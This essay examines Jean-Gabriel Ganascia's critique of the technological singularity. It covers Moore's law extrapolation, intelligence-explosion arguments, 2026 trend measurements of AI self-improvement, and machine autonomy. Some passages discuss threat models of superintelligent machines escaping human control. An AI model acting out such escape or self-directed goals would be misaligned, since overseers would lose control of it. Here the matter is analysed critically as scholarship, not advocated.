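# Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's critique of the technological singularity as a modern myth

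## What is the technological singularity, and who set out to refute it?

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which machines surpass humans and change becomes too fast for humans to foresee or control. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and in the 2010s well-known scientists and businessmen brought related fears to a wide public. The French computer scientist and philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (2017) responded to these fears in a short book, *Le mythe de la singularité*, whose subtitle translates as "Should we fear artificial intelligence?" He regards the singularity as an end-times story presented as science. He does see dangers in AI, but in interviews he has attributed them to the people and companies that control the machines.

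### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity", in this sense, comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory and worked on early computers. He died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gives no date for the conversation, and his account of it does not mention thinking machines.

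The phrase comes from mathematics, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so that nobody can sensibly assign it a value at the point itself. A page later, Ulam describes von Neumann's way of projecting history forward as "a sort of analytic continuation", which is the technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. Together, the two metaphors seem to be about the limits of extrapolation more than a prophecy. Ulam also recalls that his friend guessed most of the political and military events around the Second World War correctly, but was then wrong to think another calamity extremely likely almost at once.

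The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He held that human survival depended on building it early, and he was hopeful about the outcome, provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

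Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, joined Good's machine to von Neumann's word. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a symposium sponsored by NASA that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He then gave a window: he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it:

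- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that wake up together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a greater intelligence would speed up progress again, and could create a still greater one in less time. He called the result a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

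Vinge also explained how he might be wrong, which critics of the idea seldom mention. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against thinking machines, and some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than their colleagues assumed. In that case, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If either doubt was correct, Vinge wrote, "we might never see a Singularity", and the growth of hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. He was much more confident that no one could stop it. If the singularity can happen, he argued, it will, because each advance brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that another gets there first. He listed human extinction among the possible results.

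In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that the singularity would arrive in 2045. He based both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. He describes the singularity as a merger of people with their machines that includes copying minds onto computers. He repeated both dates in a 2024 sequel.

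These versions do not fit together well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends existing trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. On Vinge's account, nobody can predict what comes after that arrival, and Good's explosion would break the trend with a sudden upward jump. People have since used the word even more loosely. Vinge described an event that would be hard to miss, but in July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", while adding that there was no single decisive tipping point.

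Of these dates, only Good's has clearly failed. But in a 2024 interview, Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?*, Ganascia said that Vinge and other writers had predicted the singularity for 2023 and that it had plainly not come. Thirty years from 1993 is 2023, but Vinge gave 2030 as his latest date.

### Singularity, AGI and superintelligence

The singularity is an event, while two terms often used in its place, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, refer to kinds of machine or mind. AGI means a machine that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. AGI could exist without a singularity if progress slowed once machines reached the human level. Vinge also allowed for a singularity without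 AGI, brought on by enhanced human brains.

Ganascia distinguishes the singularity, AGI and superintelligence in much the same way. In the Visionary Marketing interview, he described the singularity as a supposed break in human history, after which humanity disappears, submits to the machines, or survives by downloading its consciousness onto computers. He called AGI "a different kettle of fish" and described it as the belief that machines can already mimic some human cognitive functions and will one day emulate them all. That belief does not involve downloading minds. He still links the two because the singularity presupposes that a general intelligence exists and that machines can reproduce it. Superintelligence, in his account, concerns the day when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence.

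Ganascia also rejects AGI, arguing that intelligence cannot be general because it differs from person to person. He cites the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences and brain scans that show different people using different areas. This argument counts against the idea of a single faculty called intelligence, but much less against AGI as most people define it, since a machine with a hundred separate abilities would qualify if they covered the range of human cognition. Ganascia accepts that machines may come to emulate each human cognitive capacity better than humans perform it, but he denies that this would make them more intelligent than us, because they would not be conscious. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerns performance and does not require consciousness, so the machine Ganascia describes would come close to meeting it. The two men therefore disagree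 partly about what the word "intelligence" means, but their more substantial disagreement is about whether such a machine could come to act against the people who use it.

### The warnings of 2014 to 2017

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that a machine far more capable than humans could be very hard to control, and that giving it a badly chosen goal could then be catastrophic. Several famous people soon voiced similar fears. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in a public question-and-answer session that he was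 among those concerned about superintelligence. Musk repeated his warning to a meeting of American state governors in July 2017, after Ganascia's book had come out.

The book's publisher, Éditions du Seuil, presents these warnings and the singularity as one movement in its blurb. It calls Kurzweil and Bostrom "technogurus", says that Hawking and Gates share their outlook and worry about it, and describes the movement as a new millenarianism, a belief that the present age is about to end and a transformed one to begin. This groups together people with different views. Kurzweil looks forward to 2045, while Hawking, Musk and Gates were issuing warnings and fixed no year. Bostrom deliberately avoids the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence*, partly because it had picked up millenarian overtones. An argument against Kurzweil's timetable therefore may not answer Bostrom's fears.

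### Ganascia and his book

Ganascia was born in 1955. According to *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia*, by the research project How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?, he took a master's degree in AI in Paris in 1980 and another in philosophy in 1981. He told La Réserve Magazine, in *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, that having studied engineering and philosophy, he wanted to use machines to analyse thought. His military service, in a unit that studied night surveillance images, pushed him in the same direction, as he wondered whether a program could spare people whole nights in front of a screen.

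Ganascia's 1983 doctorate was on knowledge-based systems, programs that reason from stored facts and rules. His second thesis, in 1987, was on symbolic learning, in which a program works out explicit rules from examples, according to *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia* in Polytechnique Insights. In 1988 he became a professor of computer science at the Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, now part of Sorbonne University, where he is now professor emeritus. His fields still include machine learning, along with computational ethics, the attempt to write programs that examine the consequences of an action before taking it and then choose according to rules set by people. Under the name Gabriel Naëj, he has also written a novel about mind uploading, in which a young man's dead mother has arranged to come back as a robot.

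Ganascia also spent five years as chair of COMETS, the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research. The CNRS dates his appointment as chair to September 2016 in *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia*. COMETS lists him as an ordinary member from 2012 to 2016 and as chair until 2021, when the lawyer Christine Noiville succeeded him, though some later profiles still give him the post. He was chair when the book appeared, but the book is his own work. The committee publishes formal opinions on research ethics and stays out of scientific controversies.

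*Le mythe de la singularité* is a 135-page book that Seuil published in "Science ouverte", a series for general readers. The series editor was the physicist Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond, whom Ganascia names in the record he deposited in the open archive HAL in April 2017. Japanese, Portuguese, Korean and Arabic translations followed, according to the profile *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia* by SCAI, Sorbonne University's centre for AI. Ganascia had been writing about AI for general readers since *L'Âme machine* ("the machine soul", Seuil, 1990).

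### An epistemological critique

Ganascia's critique belongs to the French tradition of *épistémologie*. The word is usually translated as "epistemology", which in English means the theory of knowledge in general, but in French it more often means the critical study of the sciences, including how a given science forms its concepts, what counts as evidence in it, and how far its results justify the claims people make in its name. Gaston Bachelard and Georges Canguilhem are its best-known twentieth-century practitioners. Ganascia has worked in this field, with papers in 2008 and 2010 on the epistemology of computer experiments and of AI.

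A critic of this kind can challenge the forecast without proposing a rival date. He asks whether growth in computing power could be evidence for the end of human control. If it could not, the forecast lacks a foundation, whatever machines later do. But showing that an argument is bad does not show that its conclusion is false, and a singularity could still arrive for reasons that Kurzweil never gave. Ganascia sometimes goes further and makes forecasts of his own, which events can count against. He told Visionary Marketing that "Machines are not going to become autonomous", and he told La Réserve Magazine that they would not start writing great novels.

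His case rests on four claims. The first is that believers in the singularity extrapolate from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, much further than the evidence allows. The second is that computation is not autonomy, since a machine may carry out a task without step-by-step direction and still never set its own goals. The third is that the story of the singularity has the form of a religious myth. The neuroscientist Yehezkel Ben-Ari (2017), in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers*, was struck by the parallel the book draws with the monotheistic religions and their faith in a better world. The fourth is that the people who promote the story have interests in it. In the 2024 interview, Ganascia named Altman and Musk as the people to be wary of.

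## Does Moore's law point to a singularity?

Forecasts of the singularity often start from computer chips. For about half a century, manufacturers doubled the number of components on a chip roughly every two years, and Kurzweil treats that doubling as one stretch of a much longer acceleration that leads to the singularity in 2045. Ganascia objects to this kind of extrapolation, and other critics have worked out his objection in detail. *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (Leroux and Larivée, 2025), for example, takes Ganascia's book as its starting point. Leroux and Larivée present their arguments about Moore's law as their own, so their reasoning may include steps that his does not.

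The objection greatly weakens Kurzweil's timetable but matters much less for Good's intelligence explosion, which requires machines that improve machines and would work with any sort of hardware.

### What Moore projected

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. He had noticed that the cost of each component was falling quickly. In a recollection quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he says that he plotted a curve from his few data points and extended it by ten years.

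The number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling about once a year. A chip of 1965 held about 64 components, and ten doublings multiply that by 2¹⁰, or 1,024:

64 × 1,024 = 65,536

Moore rounded this to 65,000. He saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years, but called the longer term "a bit more uncertain". According to the encyclopaedia article *Moore's law*, he described the exercise in 2015 as "a wild extrapolation".

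Moore's prediction turned out roughly right, and in 1975 he slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years. The often-quoted figure of 18 months, which Leroux and Larivée mistakenly attach to the 1965 observation, comes from David House, a later colleague of Moore's at Intel. House was estimating computer performance, not the number of components.

The choice of doubling rate matters little over a few years but enormously over several decades. Sixty years of yearly doubling would have put 2⁶⁶ components, about 74 billion billion, on a chip by 2025. Nvidia's B200, an AI processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon. Yearly doubling, which was accurate for ten years, gives a figure about 350 million times too high after sixty.

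### An observation about an industry

Moore himself said that his law was not a law in any real sense. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls it an "economic-technical regularity", which sixty years of data have confirmed but need not last forever. Kressel, writing for the OECD, likewise describes it as an observation rather than a physical law.

Moore's law held so regularly partly because the industry planned around it. Soft Machines' *Moore’s Law, past and future* describes it as an organising principle for chip makers and their suppliers, and so a self-fulfilling prophecy. A company designing a chip to sell in three years had to assume that its rivals would meet the schedule, and equipment makers worked to the same dates. From the 1990s until 2016 the industry published shared roadmaps. A trend like this can be very dependable while everyone keeps paying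 for it, but it can also stop for commercial rather than physical reasons.

The objection draws on the problem of induction. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no number of past cases proves that the next one will be like them. This alone is not a useful objection to Kurzweil, since it applies equally to weather forecasts. But a forecaster needs some reason to think that whatever produced a trend will keep producing it. The trend in chips continued mainly because engineers kept making transistors smaller, and transistors can only get so small.

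Leroux and Larivée point to the physical limits on Moore's law. Kressel puts the smallest features on a chip at about 30 microns in the early days and about 5 nanometres now, although "5 nanometres" is also a trade name for a manufacturing process whose actual features are mostly larger. Silicon atoms sit about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so there isn't much room to shrink them further. Some benefits of shrinking ended long ago. Until about 2005, a smaller transistor also used proportionately less power, which let manufacturers raise the clock speed with each generation. Then current began to leak through the components, and most processors have run at a few gigahertz ever since.

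Technologists disagree about whether Moore's law has already ended. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks declared it over after a "solid fifty year run". In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, pronounced it dead while presenting new graphics processors, and a few days later the head of Intel insisted that it was alive. Leroux and Larivée note that each man had a commercial interest in his claim. Nvidia's products get their speed from doing many calculations in parallel, whereas Intel wanted investors to believe in further miniaturisation.

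But computers could still get faster after transistors stop shrinking. Leroux and Larivée's source for the physical limit, a 2020 article by the computer scientist Charles Leiserson and colleagues called *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, is mostly about how this could happen. In one example, Leiserson's team took a simple program that multiplied two large matrices in about seven hours and rewrote it to suit the hardware, which cut the time to under half a second. Such gains don't depend on smaller transistors, though they also run out, because a program can only be optimised so far.

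### From chips to the history of the universe

Kurzweil expects a new technology to take over when silicon chips reach their limits. He agrees that progress in every technology follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. But as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) explains, he thinks a succession of technologies determines the overall shape of progress. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth such technology in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. When progress in one slowed, another replaced it, and he expects a sixth to replace the flat chip.

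So pointing out that transistors cannot shrink forever does not refute him, because he accepts it. But he now relies on a different induction, from four past handovers to a fifth, and the first four do not guarantee another. So far, no new kind of hardware has replaced silicon, and the companies that train large AI systems have mostly responded by buying far more silicon chips.

Kurzweil also extends his law of accelerating returns well beyond computers, from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through life, brains and human technology to the singularity in the 2040s, which he has called our "destiny". *Making AI Inevitable* describes how this turned a reflection on hardware into a claim about the purpose of the universe. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), critics dismiss such attempts to unify biological and technological change as speculative and empirically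 unsound, and sometimes as pseudo-science.

Someone has to choose which events go on the curve. In his review of Ganascia's book, Ben-Ari raises his own objection that Kurzweil leaves out the mass extinctions. He lists six, at 445, 370, 250, 200 and 66 million years ago and 13,000 years ago. The gaps between them are about 75, 120, 50, 134 and 66 million years, which is nothing like an exponential pattern. The objection is only partly successful, because Kurzweil claims that innovations speed up, not disasters, and he could reply that mammals flourished after the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. But it does show that the history of life was not the smooth, uninterrupted process the curve suggests, and that choosing different events changes the curve's shape.

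The choice of events is a more serious problem. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil takes milestones from fifteen lists and plots how long ago each happened against the time until the next one. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps getting shorter towards the present. But people remember recent events in finer detail than remote ones. A list might give one entry to the origin of complex cells and separate entries to the computer and the personal computer. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2006, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, that the same kind of chart, if drawn in earlier periods, would also have shown a singularity just ahead. If he is right, the chart is weak evidence for a singularity in the 2040s.

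Even recent technologies often depart from a smooth exponential. Opinions Libres' *La dérive des exponentielles*, a French critique, gives solar power and DNA sequencing as examples alongside chips. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2012, much faster than Moore's law. It then hardly changed for about three years, so a projection made from the trend in 2012 would have been badly wrong by 2015.

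### Can a smooth curve predict a rupture?

Leroux and Larivée also accuse believers in the singularity of contradicting themselves by assuming that Moore's law will continue without a break and then using it to predict a sudden break in history. Some regular processes can have abrupt results, though exponential growth can't, so the contradiction doesn't follow from regularity alone.

Suppose that a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to a tenth of its current level, so that dx/dt = 0.1x. The solution is an exponential, which doubles about every seven years. It eventually exceeds any given number, but it is finite at every date, and no year marks a break in its growth.

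Now suppose that the growth rate is proportional to the square of the level, so that dx/dt = 0.1x². At the start, when x is 1, the two quantities grow equally fast. But when x has doubled, the second one grows four times as fast as it did at first, and not just twice as fast. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1 − 1/x = 0.1t, which rearranges to:

x = 1/(1 − 0.1t)

| Year | Rate 0.1x (exponential) | Rate 0.1x² |
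|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no value |

In year 10 the formula divides by zero, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense, although the rule stayed the same throughout. One can therefore assume a continuous process and derive a rupture from it without contradiction, provided that growth feeds back on itself strongly enough. Any power of x greater than one is enough, not only the square.

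Moore's law describes exponential growth, so it has no singularity at any date. Kurzweil claims that the rate of exponential growth is itself rising exponentially, but that still gives a finite number for every year. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He selected that threshold himself, and the curve looks much the same on either side of it.

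Neither Ben-Ari nor Leroux and Larivée credit Ganascia with this distinction between the two kinds of growth. The distinction would help his case against Kurzweil, but it would also show why that case does not apply to Good.

Nothing physical becomes infinite in practice, so if a growth curve reaches infinity on a finite date, something must change before then, and the growth itself may slow. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. Their paper in *Science* was titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, after the date on which their formula gave an infinite number of people. The curve fit the data well in 1960, but the population growth rate peaked within the decade and then fell, and the world now has a little over eight billion people. Good's argument could fail in the same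 way, so it needs evidence that the feedback would continue.

### The argument from feedback

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, presents a version of the feedback argument that does start from Moore's law. It comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, and Yudkowsky later simplified it. Suppose human engineers need two years to double the speed of computers. Once AI systems do the engineering, and run on the computers they are improving, each doubling lets them work twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are.

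Here computing speed grows in proportion to its own square, because faster computers mean both a higher starting point and faster engineers. Hutter concludes that, if the argument is valid, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, through acceleration rather than the slowdown most people expect. He doubts that a strict mathematical singularity could happen, since physics would probably prevent it, but speed could still rise a very long way before reaching physical limits.

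Good had left out the chips altogether, and the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt his argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Chalmers writes AI for a machine at the human level, AI+ for one beyond it, and AI++ for one as far above the best human as humans are above mice. In outline, he argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
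3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. Possible defeaters include a war, a deliberate ban, or people not wanting to continue. Hutter agrees with Chalmers that this last possibility, which they call disinclination, is the most likely defeater, though neither thinks it very likely. Chalmers also sets loose time limits, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon afterwards" meaning within decades.

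Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce something equivalent. The second premise depends on people building AI by a method they can extend, such as writing or training programs, because they can then improve the method and get something better. Copying a human brain without understanding it might not be such a method. The third premise is Good's original step, repeated until the machines reach AI++.

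Chalmers does not mention Moore's law in these premises. He thought that software was the main obstacle to AI and that extrapolating from hardware was a poor guide to when it would arrive. So even if Ganascia is right about every misuse of Moore's law, he still needs to dispute the premises to answer Chalmers. His denial that machines can become autonomous is one possible way to do that. Other critics have concentrated on the third premise.

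### Do returns diminish faster than intelligence grows?

An intelligence explosion requires more than a series of improvements. If each new machine's gain in intelligence is half the size of the one before, a series that starts at 1 goes to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and never reaches 2. To rule this out, Chalmers proposes a proportionality thesis, that a given increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Probably the most important question about the intelligence explosion is whether something like this thesis is true.

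*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, lists diminishing returns among several reasons for doubt. Walsh does not consider the basic idea wild. Computing has benefited from several exponential trends, including a doubling every 19 months in the number of calculations per unit of energy. He regrets that the singularity's association with life extension has distracted people from a serious question about self-improving machines, to which he argues the answer is probably no.

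The philosopher David Thorstad developed the case further in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, published in 2024. He thinks that the hypothesis needs very strong evidence, because it predicts growth that accelerates for a long time, and he finds that its defenders have not provided any. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
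- A single slow step can hold up a whole process, however fast the other steps become.
- Machines need energy, materials and money.
- Large gains in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

For the first of these he draws on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the Moore's law curve looks steady only because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

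This is good evidence for diminishing returns, but it does not prove Good wrong. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. Over the same period, from 1971 to 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. The number of human researchers did not grow in step with chip density, but the number of AI researchers might, since a company with more computing power can run more copies of a program. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as chip density, it would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work.

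That comparison overstates the case for an intelligence explosion, though, because a chip with twice as many transistors does not make a researcher twice as good. Thorstad's point about modest gains applies here. Computer scientists led by Neil Thompson found that steady improvement in several fields, including chess, Go and weather prediction, had required exponentially more computing power. If a similar relation holds for research ability, exponential growth in hardware produces only roughly linear growth in intelligence.

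Economists often frame the dispute with an equation much like the earlier ones. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research, so better software makes research more effective. Then dA/dt is proportional to some power of A, and the exponent combines the benefit of better researchers with the growing difficulty of the problems. If the exponent is above one, growth accelerates so quickly that A becomes infinite at a finite date. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential, and if it is below one, growth is slower than exponential even though AI keeps improving itself. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, tried to estimate the relevant returns in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024). It found values near the threshold, with too much uncertainty to tell whether the true value is above or below it. Economists are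 still studying the question, and Cunningham and colleagues took it up in September 2026 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Even an exponent above one would not help much if the research had a bottleneck. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing time, and an agent that thinks a thousand times faster would still have to wait for the results. If a tenth of the work cannot go any faster, the whole process can speed up at most tenfold. Defenders of the explosion reply that a cleverer researcher would choose better experiments and run smaller ones. Both arguments have merit, but nobody has yet observed a laboratory where AI does all the research.

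### Where the curves stand in 2026

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, which is growth of about 41% a year. It is no longer the trend that people in AI watch most closely. Engineers still fit more transistors on a processor, partly by joining several pieces of silicon into one product, but progress is slower and more expensive than in the 1990s.

The computing power that companies use to train their largest AI models has grown much faster. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that it had grown four to five times a year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. Better chips account for only a small part of this growth, and most of it comes from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Ben Cottier and colleagues found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had risen by a factor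 of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and they expected runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027. If a billion-dollar run took place in 2027 and the cost kept rising at that rate, a single run would cost more than the world's present annual output by about 2040. The growth in computing power therefore has to slow well before Kurzweil's date, unless something other than spending drives it.

Software has improved as well. Opinions Libres observed in 2016 that it was hard to tell how much of AI's progress came from better algorithms and how much from better hardware. Researchers have since made some progress on this. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly five to fourteen months.

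All of these figures describe what goes into an AI system. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tries to measure what the systems can do. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, which METR calls the model's 50% time horizon.

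METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using METR's stricter horizon for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

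METR has since given an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. The figures can therefore no longer show whether progress at the frontier is speeding up or slowing down. A 16-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can replace an employee for two days, because a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and METR's tasks have clearer instructions and more easily scored results than ordinary work.

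Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has climbed fairly steadily, at about 14 points a year according to Epoch's September 2026 update. An intelligence explosion should make the score rise faster and faster, but so far it has sped up once and has not kept accelerating. However, the index's points have no natural unit, so steady growth in the score could hide faster growth in something else.

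### How much AI research does AI do?

The more direct test of Good's argument is whether AI systems have begun to do the work of improving AI. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build them. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had produced more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a person may still have decided what to write and why.

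In a later post, from September 2026, Anthropic tried to address this by rating who leads each piece of work. It found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and no outside group has repeated the exercise. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If those tasks took up 26% of the time and Claude finished them instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, and research as a whole would go only about a third faster.

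OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security, reporting on the announcement, said that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

Kirgis and colleagues report an independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the models have improved since, but the rejections suggest that the agents' research judgement lagged behind their ability to write code and run experiments.

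All this is evidence that the feedback Good described has started in a weak form, but not yet that it is strong enough for an explosion. Companies would see gains of this kind, at least at first, whether the exponent was above or below one.

### Does the objection apply to the newer curves?

Much of Ganascia's argument against extrapolating Moore's law also applies to METR's doubling time, which is likewise an observed regularity and comes from a much shorter record. Suppose the time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would require about 3.4 doublings, which would take ten months at 89 days each or 22 months at 196 days each. METR's table supports either rate, depending on which years one includes, and the two dates move further apart with every doubling, so such a curve is not a sound basis for predicting what will happen in 2045.

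The newer forecasts have some advantages over Kurzweil's, however. They usually look ahead a few years rather than forty, so events can quickly prove them wrong. They are also based on measurements of how well machines perform, whereas Kurzweil had to assume that more calculations per second would bring more intelligence. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* objects to that assumption, arguing that efficient computing is necessary for modern AI but does not seem sufficient for a singularity. The objection does not apply in quite the same way to a curve that tracks completed tasks, although one can still question whether they are the right tasks.

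The objection that every exponential ends is correct, but it gives no date. Moore projected his trend for ten years and it lasted about fifty, though engineers repeatedly announced that the end was close. The objection justifies wide margins around a forecast, but it is no better a reason to expect progress to stop next year than Kurzweil's charts are to expect the singularity in 2045.

Ganascia's argument does not depend on progress stopping. In a 2018 article for The UNESCO Courier, he wrote that machines were already exceeding human cognitive faculties in most fields, but denied that they threaten humanity's existence. His reason, which is unrelated to chips or growth rates, is that machines have no will of their own and stay subject to the objectives people assign them.

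## Does more computing power make a machine autonomous?

Many forecasters of the singularity assume that a machine with enough computing power will eventually escape human control. Ganascia thinks they confuse how well a machine performs with whether it has aims of its own. He explains this most fully in a 2018 article for a French defence journal and in his 2024 interview with Visionary Marketing.

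### The route and the destination

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". Ganascia (2018) recalls in *La révolution de l’Intelligence artificielle (IA) en autonomie* that it first applied to cities and states that made their own laws, and that Enlightenment philosophers extended it to individuals. For Rousseau and Kant, a free person knowingly adopts rules and keeps to them, while someone who does whatever he likes from one moment to the next is a slave to his desires. The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, submission to a law from outside, and Ganascia counts hunger, pain and anger among such laws.

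Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous in the technical sense because no human intervenes between its sensors and its wheels. When a passenger tells it to go to the swimming pool, it uses its cameras and satellite positioning to work out which streets to take and when to brake. A car with philosophical autonomy would also choose the destination. It might refuse to go to the pool because the parking there is awkward, or because it would rather do something else. Ganascia points out that such a car would be useless, and he prefers to call existing self-driving cars automata.

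Andler and Khamassi (2026), a philosopher and a specialist in robot learning, make nearly the same distinction in *IA, quo vadis ?*. A submarine that recovers an object from a wreck picks its own path, but its operator decided to send it there and a programmer wrote its instructions. They call this derived autonomy, and contrast it with original autonomy, which would include choosing the mission. They argue that fears of a hostile superintelligence presuppose original autonomy, and they find it hard to give any substance to the idea that a machine could acquire it.

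The disobedient car is an odd illustration of Kant, though, because a car that refuses on a whim looks more like a slave of desire than a free person. A Kantian car would adopt a rule, such as never driving faster than is safe, and keep to it whatever the passenger wanted. Engineers can already program a car to do that, but Ganascia would reply that the rule then belongs to the engineers. Philosophical autonomy therefore depends on where a rule comes from, and whether a machine obeys does not prove whether it has a will.

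Ganascia also accepts that people never fully achieve autonomy in this sense. A fighter pilot can black out during a sharp turn, and an autopilot that holds the course until he recovers helps him do what he intended. For Ganascia, the real revolution would be machines that help people be autonomous in this way.

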